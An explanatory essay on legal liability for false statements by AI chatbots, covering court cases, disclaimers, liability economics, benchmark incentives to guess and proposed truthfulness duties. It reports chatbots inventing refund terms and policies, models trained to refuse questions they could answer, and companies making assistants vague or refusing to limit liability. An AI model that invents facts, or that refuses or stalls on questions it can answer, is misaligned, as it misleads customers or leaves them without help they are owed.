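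Chiu cites the supermarket company Tesco as an example of the regulatory risk. Tesco published an inflated profit forecast in August 2014, and in 2017 the FCA required it to compensate investors. The FCA found that sufficiently senior people below the board knew the figure was false, but did not suggest that the board knew. If an AI model had invented the figure, there might have been nobody senior who knew it was false, and the FCA would have had to show that Tesco could reasonably have been expected to notice.

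## Does a warning that the AI can be wrong protect the company?

Most general assistants display a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes", and their terms of use include a longer version. Deception depends on what the audience understands, so the argument that a disclaimer protects the company is that someone who knows an answer may be wrong will check it, and if she acts on it unchecked, she has chosen to take the risk. ICLE's objection to the FTC's 2026 proposal relies partly on this argument.

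A warning can help a company by changing what people take a statement to mean, or by serving as evidence that the company was careful. Evidence of care helps only where the law requires fault, as in negligence or in the Chinese ruling on the promised 100,000 yuan, in which the developer's notices counted in its favour. Under strict liability, a warning protects the coat shop only if it stops the customer from believing the chatbot's false promise or acting on it.

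### What users are supposed to know already

Aesthetify argued that the public knows chatbots make mistakes and treats their answers as unreliable until checked. It added that patients would look at the doctors' profiles on its website, which were accurate. The Hamm judges replied that no general experience supports this view of consumers. They said many people particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. They also doubted that the clinic would have installed a chatbot if it expected its customers to distrust it.

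The judges cited no survey for this. German judges may use their own knowledge to assess how consumers understand a statement if they belong to its audience, and these judges thought they did. The British survey of young investors suggests that they were only half right about consumers. Most respondents knew that AI can be inaccurate, yet more than a third thought it was fine to base an investment solely on its output. This hurts Aesthetify's argument more than ignorance would, because it suggests that knowing about errors does not stop many people from relying on the answers.

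Google made a similar argument about its AI Overviews before the Munich court LG München I, saying that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. Some readers see only the front page, so a publisher can be liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, whatever the article inside explains. An overview also makes sense by itself, and the judges added that it would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

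Both courts' point about usefulness does not make every warning ineffective. People consult weather forecasts that they know can be wrong, and a developer could ask users to check only the answers that matter. Neither court had to assess a clear warning. The Munich judges noted that the overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable, and the Hamm judgment describes no notice beside the chatbot's answers. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the Munich court found a disclaimer insufficient, but the judgment does not go that far.

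### Small print and the main message

US regulators judge an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* requires companies to disclose any information needed to prevent deception "prominently and unambiguously". The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, said in a 2000 statement on advertising that accurate text may not make up for a misleading headline, because reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline. The FTC also criticises small type, weak contrast and legal jargon in its guidance.

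In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a mailing was deceptive even though its small print was accurate. The company had posted cheques for about $3.50 to people and small businesses. Small print on the back disclosed that anyone who cashed the cheque was signing up for internet access, with monthly charges on their phone bill.

The usual AI warning gives customers less information than that small print did. A customer who reads "AI can make mistakes" under a promise of a sixty-day refund does not learn that the promise is wrong or what the shop's real terms are. She may reasonably conclude that the promise is probably right. The shop knows its own terms, yet it is asking her to go back and confirm what it has just told her. Air Canada failed on much the same point when it could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another.

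Disclaimers work better for someone who only passes on another person's information. In *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty* (2004), an Australian estate agent had printed an inaccurate survey diagram in a brochure for an expensive waterfront property. In small print, the agent stated that it could not guarantee information from its sources. The High Court held, by three votes to two, that the agent had not misled the buyers, who were wealthy and had professional advisers. This reasoning might help a company whose assistant quotes a named website, but it would not help a shop describing its own refunds, because the shop has no outside source.

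### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The best authority for disclaimers comes from defamation law. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group whose board he sat on, and it falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes Judge Tracie Cason's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccurate answers. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that Riehl had received fictional answers before and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's information. He established within ninety minutes that the accusation was false.

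Cason ruled against Walters on three independent grounds. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact without trying to verify it.

Walters had also failed to show fault. He argued that releasing a model known to hallucinate was negligent, but Cason thought this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care could protect a developer. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert said the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and Walters offered no expert evidence in reply.

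Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

The warnings contributed to the first two reasons, but each also rested on other facts. Goldman notes that if standard disclaimers were enough to defeat liability, nobody could win a defamation case over generated text. He also points out that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry standard by which Cason judged its care.

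A defamation court has reasons to give warnings more weight than a consumer court would. Defamation law protects the person a statement describes, and a false statement hurts that person's reputation only if somebody else might believe it. Riehl was sceptical, so the statement did not harm Walters. Consumer law protects the reader, and the FTC asks whether the answer is likely to mislead an ordinary customer. Few customers have Riehl's experience or a journalist's habit of checking.

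The US Constitution also limits defamation claims by requiring fault, so a developer's warnings are relevant as evidence that it took care. Misleading commercial speech has no such protection. AEI, a think tank, approves of an approach under which a newspaper whose journalist copies a false accusation from an AI tool is more likely to be liable than the tool's developer. That makes sense for journalists, whose job includes verifying what they publish, but not for shoppers.

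Cason's first reason is open to dispute even within defamation law. A newspaper can be liable for printing a damaging rumour even if it notes that the rumour may be untrue. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that general disclaimers should not protect AI companies either, for similar reasons.

### Warnings that a court has not seen

In a second US case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to sue in Delaware over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google argued that its warnings made it unreasonable for anyone to believe the statements and showed that it had not acted with malice, but no one had yet established what the warnings were.

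Judge Adams refused to consider the warnings at that stage, because nothing in the record showed their wording, how prominent they were, or whether the people who asked about Starbuck had seen them. She distinguished the Georgia case, which ended only after both sides had gathered evidence confirming which warnings Riehl had received. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed a defamatory statement, so a case there would not necessarily fail because one reader was sceptical.

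Starbuck alleges that he complained to Google several times, including in two letters that its legal department received before the first of the 22 statements. If he can prove this, a general warning will be a weak defense, because Google would have known about a particular problem. Starbuck alleges intentional falsehood, and Adams observed that Google had cited no decision on how a disclaimer affects such a claim.

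Starbuck also relied on an answer from Google's own AI, which said that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. This put Google in the awkward position of arguing that the answer was unreliable. Adams let the figure stand because at this stage she had to accept any allegation that could be true.

The court also refused to dismiss Walters's claim in January 2024, according to his brief in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), more than a year before it ruled for OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly in 2023 that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers least "of anybody on Earth". Such a remark is a blunt warning to users, but it also helps a claimant show that the company knew ChatGPT could be wrong.

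Other claimants can point to readers who believed the AI. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely described it as being sued by the state's attorney general. Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts and that the company seeks more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota courts in January 2026. If the company can prove that the overview caused the cancellations, Google will find it hard to argue that reasonable readers do not take such text as fact.

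Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, compares the case with English law, which requires a claimant to show serious harm to reputation. Walters's claim would probably fail in England too, because the accusation's only reader did not believe it, and the court would not need to decide what the warnings meant. Tedone adds that as people come to trust AI more, courts will find it harder to assume that users who have been warned do not take its answers as fact.

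### Terms of use and slogans

The developers' warnings look different next to their advertising. The terms below come from ICLE's comments to the FTC, and the slogans are among those the FTC cites in its 2026 proposal on AI accuracy.

| Developer | Terms of use | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answers may be inaccurate, and users must evaluate them | "Meet your thinking partner" |
| Anthropic | Answers may contain material errors "even if they appear accurate", and users should confirm them independently | Claude is "safe, accurate, and secure" |
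| xAI | Answers may be inaccurate, and users should not rely on them as the truth | Grok is a "truth-seeking AI companion" |

ICLE thinks a court might well dismiss the Grok slogan as puffery, and that the detailed warnings outweigh such broad claims. But it accepts that terms of service cannot always cure a deceptive claim. The outcome probably depends on how specific the claim is. If a company advertised a 1% error rate and its assistant got 10% of answers wrong, a sentence in the terms about possible inaccuracies would not stop the advertisement from being deceptive.

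The companies' users are also less cautious than the terms tell them to be. Google's terms tell people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC cites Anthropic's own research on people who consult Claude about relationships and personal development. The FTC's 90% figure for unchecked answers also originally came from Anthropic, but the agency took it from a Forbes column, so it is weak evidence of how many people check answers elsewhere.

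Medical disclaimers have become rare in the answers themselves. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave models from several developers 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers to the questions that contained a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

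The models that interpreted images more accurately tended to warn less. This is hard to justify, because patients who could recognise the remaining errors would hardly need the assistant. The study counted warnings within answers, not notices elsewhere on the screen. Its newest models date from 2025, so the figures may not describe the assistants people use now.

### Do warnings change what people do?

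In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a general disclaimer and two other ways of making people more careful. The 400 participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's advice. The three measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not help people rely on the model when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong.

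A company could cite the first of these results to show it was careful. The second is more relevant to deception, because if a warning makes people somewhat more suspicious of everything, the coat buyer still can't tell that the sixty-day promise is the false answer.

A warning about a particular answer appears to help more than a general one. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began an answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Even with the first-person wording, some participants still accepted wrong answers.

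Warning about only some answers may make people trust the others too much. Pennycook and colleagues found this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In an experiment with 5,271 participants, seeing warnings on some false headlines made people rate unmarked false headlines as more accurate. If an assistant flags its doubtful answers, users might likewise assume the rest are reliable.

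### Warnings that could plausibly work

A warning is most likely to protect a company if it addresses the particular risk, appears with the answer and is consistent with how the company markets the product. A shop's warning that "This assistant cannot agree discounts", for example, addresses a particular risk. It would weaken a customer's claim that the chatbot had apparent authority to offer a discount, because the shop would have told customers the limits of what the chatbot may promise. It would help much less if the chatbot misdescribed the shop's existing refund terms, because the customer would be relying on the chatbot for information rather than for a concession.

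For a general assistant, a useful warning might state that the model found no source for a figure, or that its information is older than the event the user asked about. Riehl knew something similar about the lawsuit he asked about, which gave him a better reason for doubt than any standing notice. DeepSeek promised the Italian authority that it would put notices inside answers on sensitive subjects. This is a step in the same direction, but those notices do not depend on whether the particular answer is doubtful. A model can give useful warnings only if it can detect its own uncertainty, and developers have less reason to train it to express doubt when tests reward guessing.

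The way a company uses a chatbot can also contradict the warning. Aesthetify's chatbot ended each false answer with an offer to book an appointment. If a line below had advised patients to verify the doctors' qualifications, the offer would still have encouraged them to book right away. An investment firm would similarly contradict its own warning if it told clients not to rely on its assistant's advice while advertising the assistant as a replacement for an adviser.

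A specific warning can also count against the company, because it is evidence that the company knew where its system goes wrong. The Hamm judges thought it reasonable to expect the clinic to prevent an error that it could foresee and easily fix. A shop that can show a warning whenever someone asks about refunds can usually show its official returns policy instead.

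## Does liability push companies toward more truthful models?

A shop can show customers its official returns policy at little cost. Most other ways of making its chatbot more accurate cost more, such as testing it, paying for a better model or having employees review conversations. Whether liability gives the company enough reason to spend that money depends on how much of the harm from the chatbot's errors it has to pay for.

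### What a company saves by making fewer errors

The economic argument for liability comes from the study of accidents. A company that must compensate people for its false statements will spend money on accuracy until the next improvement costs more than it saves in compensation. If compensation covers all the harm, this level of spending is also best for society, because further improvement would cost more than the harm it prevented. Hinojosa applies this reasoning to customer chatbots, arguing that companies will improve accuracy, set clearer limits and keep people involved if they have to honour a chatbot's promises, but have a reason to deploy poor systems if they can disown those promises.

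Suppose the coat chain's chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a year and 2% of them are false. If 2,000 customers each rely on one of these 20,000 false answers and lose €200, the total harm is €400,000. If only 1% of those customers claim compensation, the chain pays 20 people a total of €4,000. Halving the errors would prevent €200,000 of harm but save the chain only €2,000. If the improvement costs €50,000 a year, customers gain four times that amount, but the chain loses €48,000.

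A company that pays for 1% of the harm will invest in accuracy only if each euro spent prevents at least €100 of harm. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by a hundred, but a claimant who lost €200 would then receive €20,000. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional.

The 1% is invented, but the real figure is probably low. Some customers never discover that the answer was false, and others won't start a dispute over €200. Moffatt went to a tribunal over $880, but few people would.

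False answers can also earn money. Suppose half of them favour the chain, as the refund promise does, and each of the 1,000 customers who rely on those answers brings in €20 of profit. Halving the errors would then cost the chain €10,000 in profit, five times what it would save in compensation. Errors that put customers off lose the chain sales, so it already has a reason to find and correct them. A company under weak liability may therefore reduce its errors overall, while most of those that remain favour it.

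### Collective actions, fines and injunctions

The table applies other legal consequences to the same chatbot. The figures are again invented and leave out lawyers' fees.

| Legal consequence | Expected cost per year | Saved by halving the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claims by 1% of the customers who lost money | €4,000 | €2,000 |
| Collective action that compensates all of them, with a 25% chance each year | €100,000 | €50,000 |
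| Fine of €1 million, with a 10% chance that halves when the errors do | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| Fine of €1 million, with a 10% chance whatever the error rate | €100,000 | Nothing |
| Injunction against three particular false answers | The cost of blocking them | Almost nothing |

The two fines cost the chain the same, but only one gives it a reason to make its chatbot more accurate overall. If a regulator acts whenever a newspaper finds one embarrassing answer, the chain will try to prevent embarrassing answers. If the regulator considers how often the chatbot was wrong and how carefully the chain tested it, as the CMA probably would in Britain, the chain has a reason to reduce errors of every kind. Florida's penalties could have the same effect if each false answer counted as a separate violation.

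Collective actions come closest to making a company pay for all the harm, but they are poorly suited to many chatbot errors. Since 2023, consumer organisations in the EU have been able to sue for compensation on behalf of many people. In Germany, consumers must register to take part, and their claims must be essentially alike. That works if a chatbot gave thousands of customers the same false refund period, but not so well if it made thousands of different mistakes. Many US consumer contracts rule out class actions and require individual arbitration, which the Supreme Court allowed in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011).

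An injunction like the one against Aesthetify gives the company a strong reason never to repeat the banned sentences but little reason to correct others. It probably deters companies mainly through the cost of the lawsuit. A clinic that reads about the case may test its own chatbot to avoid bad publicity and two sets of lawyers' fees.

Customers can also punish a company by leaving. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a market in which AI agents buy answers from generative models and resell them to users. The agents can spend money on checking the answers, and a user stops dealing with an agent after a hallucination. The risk of losing future income gives the agents an incentive to check, and they check more when more of their users care strongly about accuracy, as in law or medicine. This result is theoretical and depends on users noticing the hallucination.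 A customer who is denied a refund will notice, but someone who reads a wrong boiling point may never find out, so neither lawsuits nor competition will do much about such errors.

### Cheaper ways to reduce liability

Blocking a topic, as Aesthetify did, is usually the cheapest response to a complaint, but it suppresses true statements along with false ones. Refusing categories of questions has the same effect on a larger scale. A larger share of the chatbot's answers are then true, but customers get fewer true answers. If the chatbot instead passes the question to an employee or shows the official text, the customer still gets an answer, and it is more likely to be right.

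A company can also make its chatbot vague. "Refund periods vary, so please check our terms" is true of almost any shop, and nobody could win a case over it. If only false statements were counted, the chatbot would seem to have improved, although the customer has learned nothing. Adding a disclaimer doesn't correct a false answer, and a general disclaimer does little to help customers spot one.

Withdrawing the chatbot ends its false statements, and that may be the right outcome if the chatbot does more harm than good. In the example it does much more good than harm. If each of the 980,000 correct answers saves the chain €3 in staff time, the chatbot saves €2.94 million a year, so the chain would keep it even if it had to pay the full €400,000. Society would lose if a company withdrew a useful chatbot because it feared penalties far larger than the harm. Customers would then ask telephone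 staff, who also make mistakes, or a general assistant that probably knows less about the chain's terms.

A company can try to pass the loss to its supplier or an insurer. Economists generally want liability to fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. The economist Steven Shavell developed this principle for accident law, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to chains of companies. If several companies can each reduce the harm, any of them that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing it. A contract that made the chatbot's supplier pay for everything would give the shop less reason to provide the chatbot with its current returns policy. In practice, suppliers often cap what they will pay, so most of the risk stays with the shop, even though the supplier or developer could correct the same fault for hundreds of shops at once.

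Rules aimed at one company in the chain can also affect another in unexpected ways. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical analysis of model suppliers and adopters, well-meant safety rules may lower investment because the two have different incentives. For example, a shop might test less if it believed the law already made the developer responsible.

A shop can cheaply protect itself from liability by having its chatbot display the official terms, which also makes the chatbot's answers more accurate. The developer of a general assistant has no official text to display for most questions, so it has to train the model to recognise when its answers are likely to be wrong.

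### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that reward guessing. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026).

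Letting a model search the web or look up documents reduces hallucinations but does not remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, the model still scores better on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% sure, and award one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and minus nine for an error. At exactly 90% confidence, the average gain and loss from answering are both 0.9 points, so a less confident model does better on average by declining. For any required confidence *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

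Kalai and colleagues add that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error is likely to do, but that harm varies too much between uses for a general test to reflect it. A company that deploys a chatbot can estimate the harm to its own customers, and liability determines how much of that harm the company takes into account. The coat chain pays €4,000 for 20,000 false answers, or 20 cents each. If a correct answer saves it €3 and a refusal or false answer saves nothing, the chain gains on average from any answer with more than a 6% chance of being right. If the chain paid for all the harm, each false answer would cost it €20 on average, and it would want the chatbot to answer only when the chance of being right was above 87%.

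Accuracy, the usual measure of progress, hides this choice. It is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so it does not distinguish a wrong answer from a refusal. In 2025 OpenAI published results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined the rest. A developer that advertised only accuracy would present o4-mini as the better model, although it made almost three times as many errors.

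### What happens when developers penalise errors

Telling an existing model about a penalty doesn't reliably make it more careful. The models tested in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) kept answering hard questions as the penalty rose, even when declining would have scored better. Telling them to decide based on their own stated confidence made almost no difference. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises other experiments in which leading models did decline more often as the penalty grew, but still did not choose the best strategy. The wording of the prompt sometimes mattered more than the penalty. One small model, Llama-3-8B, answered far fewer questions when explicitly told that it could say "I don't know".

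A company can have the model state its confidence and use separate software, rather than the model's own judgement, to withhold answers below a threshold. This improved scores in the experiments, although models tend to overstate their confidence. The coat chain could check past conversations to see how often the chatbot was right when it gave 90% confidence, and adjust the threshold.

Developers can also build the penalty into training, but this can have the opposite of the intended effect. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that earned a point for a correct answer, lost points for a wrong one and got nothing for refusing. If a model starts by answering almost everything and is wrong too often, it loses points on average, so training makes it less likely to answer. Under the conditions the paper analysed, the model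 also becomes less likely to answer questions it would have got right.

Developers normally add a training term that pulls a model back toward its original behaviour. Che and colleagues proved that this pull and the incentive to answer solvable questions weaken at the same rate as the model approaches refusing everything. The average score rises from below zero to zero, so the model appears to be improving. Within ten training steps, small language models in their experiments stopped answering questions they could still solve.

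Another problem was that once a model rarely answered, a common method of adjusting rewards replaced the developers' chosen penalty with a penalty of one point. A model meant to answer only when it was more than 82% sure would then learn to answer when it was more than 50% sure. The chosen penalty would therefore be a poor guide to how cautious the model was.

To address this, Che and colleagues made the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, rewarded it for reporting that confidence accurately, and applied the threshold only when people used the model. Their models answered more questions, and got more of them right, than under the penalty rule. Milder incentives may work too. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without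 badly hurting performance, especially in larger models.

A more truthful model is technically possible, as Kalai and colleagues argue, because a model can decline questions that have no available answer. But a company under legal pressure might skip the work needed to make it decline the right questions, since a model that refuses too much also leads to fewer lawsuits.

### What companies did after false answers

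In February 2024, days after the tribunal ruled in Moffatt's favour, Ars Technica found no chatbot on Air Canada's website. The airline did not say whether the $812.02 order was the reason, and the sum was too small to explain the chatbot's absence without the worldwide publicity.

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had a similar problem in April 2025. Its support chatbot invented a policy limiting each subscription to one device and told customers about it, and some announced that they were cancelling. One of the founders apologised publicly and said the company would now label AI replies to support emails. The label told customers that AI had written the reply, but it didn't stop the chatbot from inventing policies.

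The overviews about the Munich publishers disappeared only after the publishers had complained twice. Google made its largest known changes after the press ridiculed AI Overviews in May 2024 for advising people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. It announced more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and users' posts as sources, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question. Using better sources makes answers more truthful, but showing fewer overviews only reduces how many answers people see.

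In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews gave misleading health information. Google removed them for searches such as the normal range for liver blood tests, but slightly reworded searches still produced them. A company that responds to one complaint at a time tends to fix the particular searches people complained about.

OpenAI's revised usage policies of October 2025 forbade using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without a suitable professional's involvement. After several news sites reported that ChatGPT would stop giving medical advice, an OpenAI executive replied that its behaviour had not changed. The policy could help OpenAI argue that someone misused ChatGPT, but it did not make wrong medical answers any less likely.

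DeepSeek's commitments to the Italian competition authority are the clearest case of a company promising a regulator that it would reduce hallucinations through training, but they set no target for the reduction. Companies probably also improve their systems without announcing it. Many developers have reduced hallucinations since 2023, but they also had commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much the law contributed.

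### Insurance

Insurers could charge less for liability coverage when a company's chatbot makes fewer errors. The company would then save money every year by improving the chatbot, whether or not anyone sues. Insurers also see claims from many companies and can learn which precautions work.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive. A company whose policy covers every false answer at a fixed price has little reason to prevent them. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that avoids some of this problem. It pays for losses if an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if its share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Someone therefore has to measure the tool, which many companies might not otherwise do. The policy does not cover errors the tool was already making at the time of the assessment.

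In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several other insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related losses from business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A shop whose policy contains one must itself pay for its chatbot's false promises. That gives a large chain more reason to be careful. The incentive is weaker for a small shop that could not pay a large judgment, because it would lose no more than its assets. Air AI, for example, could not pay most of the judgment in its FTC case.

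### Evidence from securities and product liability law

No published study appears to have measured whether legal exposure makes a company's AI-generated statements more accurate. Researchers could test this by comparing AI Overviews about German companies with those about similar companies elsewhere, before and after the Munich judgment. For now, the best evidence comes from older fields of law, and it applies only by analogy because people, rather than language models, produced the statements and products involved.

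Securities lawsuits are the closest comparison because they also concern false statements. In 2009 the accounting researchers Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk examined companies that had faced 827 class actions over their disclosures between 1996 and 2005. They found no evidence that the companies improved their disclosures after the lawsuits. Instead, the companies gave investors less information, even though a 1995 law had given forecasts extra protection. This resembles a chatbot becoming vague or refusing to answer.

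The comparison is weaker when a company has to disclose the information. A listed company can stop publishing forecasts but must still report its revenue. A shop has to tell customers its returns policy somehow, so liability is more likely to improve an assistant's answers about returns than its optional remarks about a solvent.

The evidence from product liability is somewhat more encouraging. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies with higher liability costs spent more on research and development, except where those costs were very high. Liability seems to have encouraged companies to improve their products when it was moderate and discouraged them when it was extreme.

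Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied the effects of lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied only a small amount of Teflon for jaw implants. Patients sued DuPont after the implants failed and their manufacturer went bankrupt. Suppliers then became reluctant to sell to implant makers, and patenting of implants fell. Similarly, an AI developer facing unlimited claims over thousands of shops' chatbots might stop supplying shops. But the developer has far more influence over what a chatbot writes than DuPont had over the design of an implant, so the case for exempting it from liability is weaker.

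### A duty not to make negligent falsehoods

If few people sue over false answers, lawmakers could regulate truthfulness directly. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed forbidding "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard would rise as models improved. The coat shop's chatbot would probably break the rule today if it had been given the correct returns policy, while a false answer to a question that no current model can answer correctly would not.

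Evans and colleagues leave out harm and intent. Harm is hard to trace, and a harm test misses people who never learn that an answer misled them, which is the main reason the coat chain pays so little. Intent is hard to apply to software. They also prefer truthfulness, where a statement matches the world, to honesty, where it matches what the system believes, because an honesty rule might let a developer profit from a system that had come to believe convenient falsehoods.

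They argue that society can hold AI to a higher standard than people. Checking everything a person says would require intolerable surveillance, whereas a company can log a chatbot's conversations and check them with other software. An AI system would also lose less than a person by being unable to lie, since a person may need to protect a secret. A certifying body could test systems before release, and an adjudicating body could rule on disputed statements afterwards. Each would catch some problems the other misses, because a certifier can miss unusual questions and an adjudicator sees only challenged statements.

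Evans and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to the proposal. Some falsehoods are useful, as in fiction and white lies, though a system can label its fiction and decline to comment where a person might tell a white lie. People who trust AI more may be harmed more by its occasional errors. Smaller developers may struggle to pay for compliance, so Evans and colleagues suggest setting the standard low at first.

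Letting a system decline to answer creates a problem they treat too lightly. Under a rule that only forbids false statements, an assistant that refuses every hard question counts as fully truthful. Competition would discourage this, since customers leave useless assistants, but it would do so least where customers have no choice, as with a bank's own chatbot.

### A duty to minimise careless speech

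In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry less about obvious hallucinations than about small errors, oversimplifications and one-sided answers. They call these "careless speech" and compare the damage to pollution. If an assistant slightly misinforms ten million people about history, nobody has a loss to sue over, but public knowledge is worse. They surveyed EU law and found no general duty on developers to build truthful models. They also argue that developers currently build guardrails to reduce liability, without making the systems truthful.

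The duty Wachter and colleagues propose would cover developers of both general and specialised models. Developers would have to align their models with reliable knowledge, draw on varied and representative sources, and report publicly on how they did so. On contested subjects, they would also have to involve the people affected, so that no company or government is the sole judge of truth.

This proposal covers harms that no lawsuit does, but it is harder to enforce than Evans and colleagues' rule. An inspector can check whether a developer consulted people and published a report, but it is much less clear how many viewpoints an answer about a war must contain. A wide range of sources adds nothing when a question has one right answer, such as a boiling point. The legal basis has also changed since 2024, when Wachter and colleagues saw the most promise in the German autocomplete ruling, because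 the Munich judgment on AI Overviews goes further.

### Objections to a truthfulness duty

In the United States, the First Amendment is the largest obstacle. ICLE argues that treating an inaccurate answer as a consumer injury would amount to punishing speech. It also warns that an overbroad approach to deception could lead developers to give consumers less information. The securities evidence gives that warning some support.

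Critics of the FTC's proposal also object that many questions have no single correct answer, which would count against a truthfulness duty too. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, describes asking three assistants to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. This is a strong objection to a duty to give the most accurate answer, but a weak one to a ban on negligent falsehoods. Such a ban would cover a wrong date for Roosevelt's death but not these lists.

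Political control is a more serious danger. Evans and colleagues warn that officials could use an adjudicating body to censor individual claims, or a certifying body to demand systems that repeat an approved view. The political origins of the FTC's 2026 proposal show that the risk is real. A body that ruled only on prices, contract terms and product facts would be less useful to a censor, though it would also leave out much of what Wachter and colleagues want to protect.

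Even without political pressure, regulators might measure the wrong thing. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), data protection authorities in Britain and Sweden have treated accuracy as a tool against hallucination, and OpenAI has used it in announcements to indicate that a model hallucinates less. If a legal duty defined accuracy the way tests do, a developer could meet it by making its model guess more.

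ZwillGen would prefer regulators to ask what a company claims about its system's performance and whether it can prove it. This approach needs no official definition of truth, but a company can escape it by making no claim, just as Workado could comply by deleting its percentage. Lawmakers could close that gap by requiring developers to publish how often a model answers wrongly and how often it declines on an agreed set of questions. Publishing both rates would show whether a model got a high accuracy score by guessing or a low error rate by refusing to answer.
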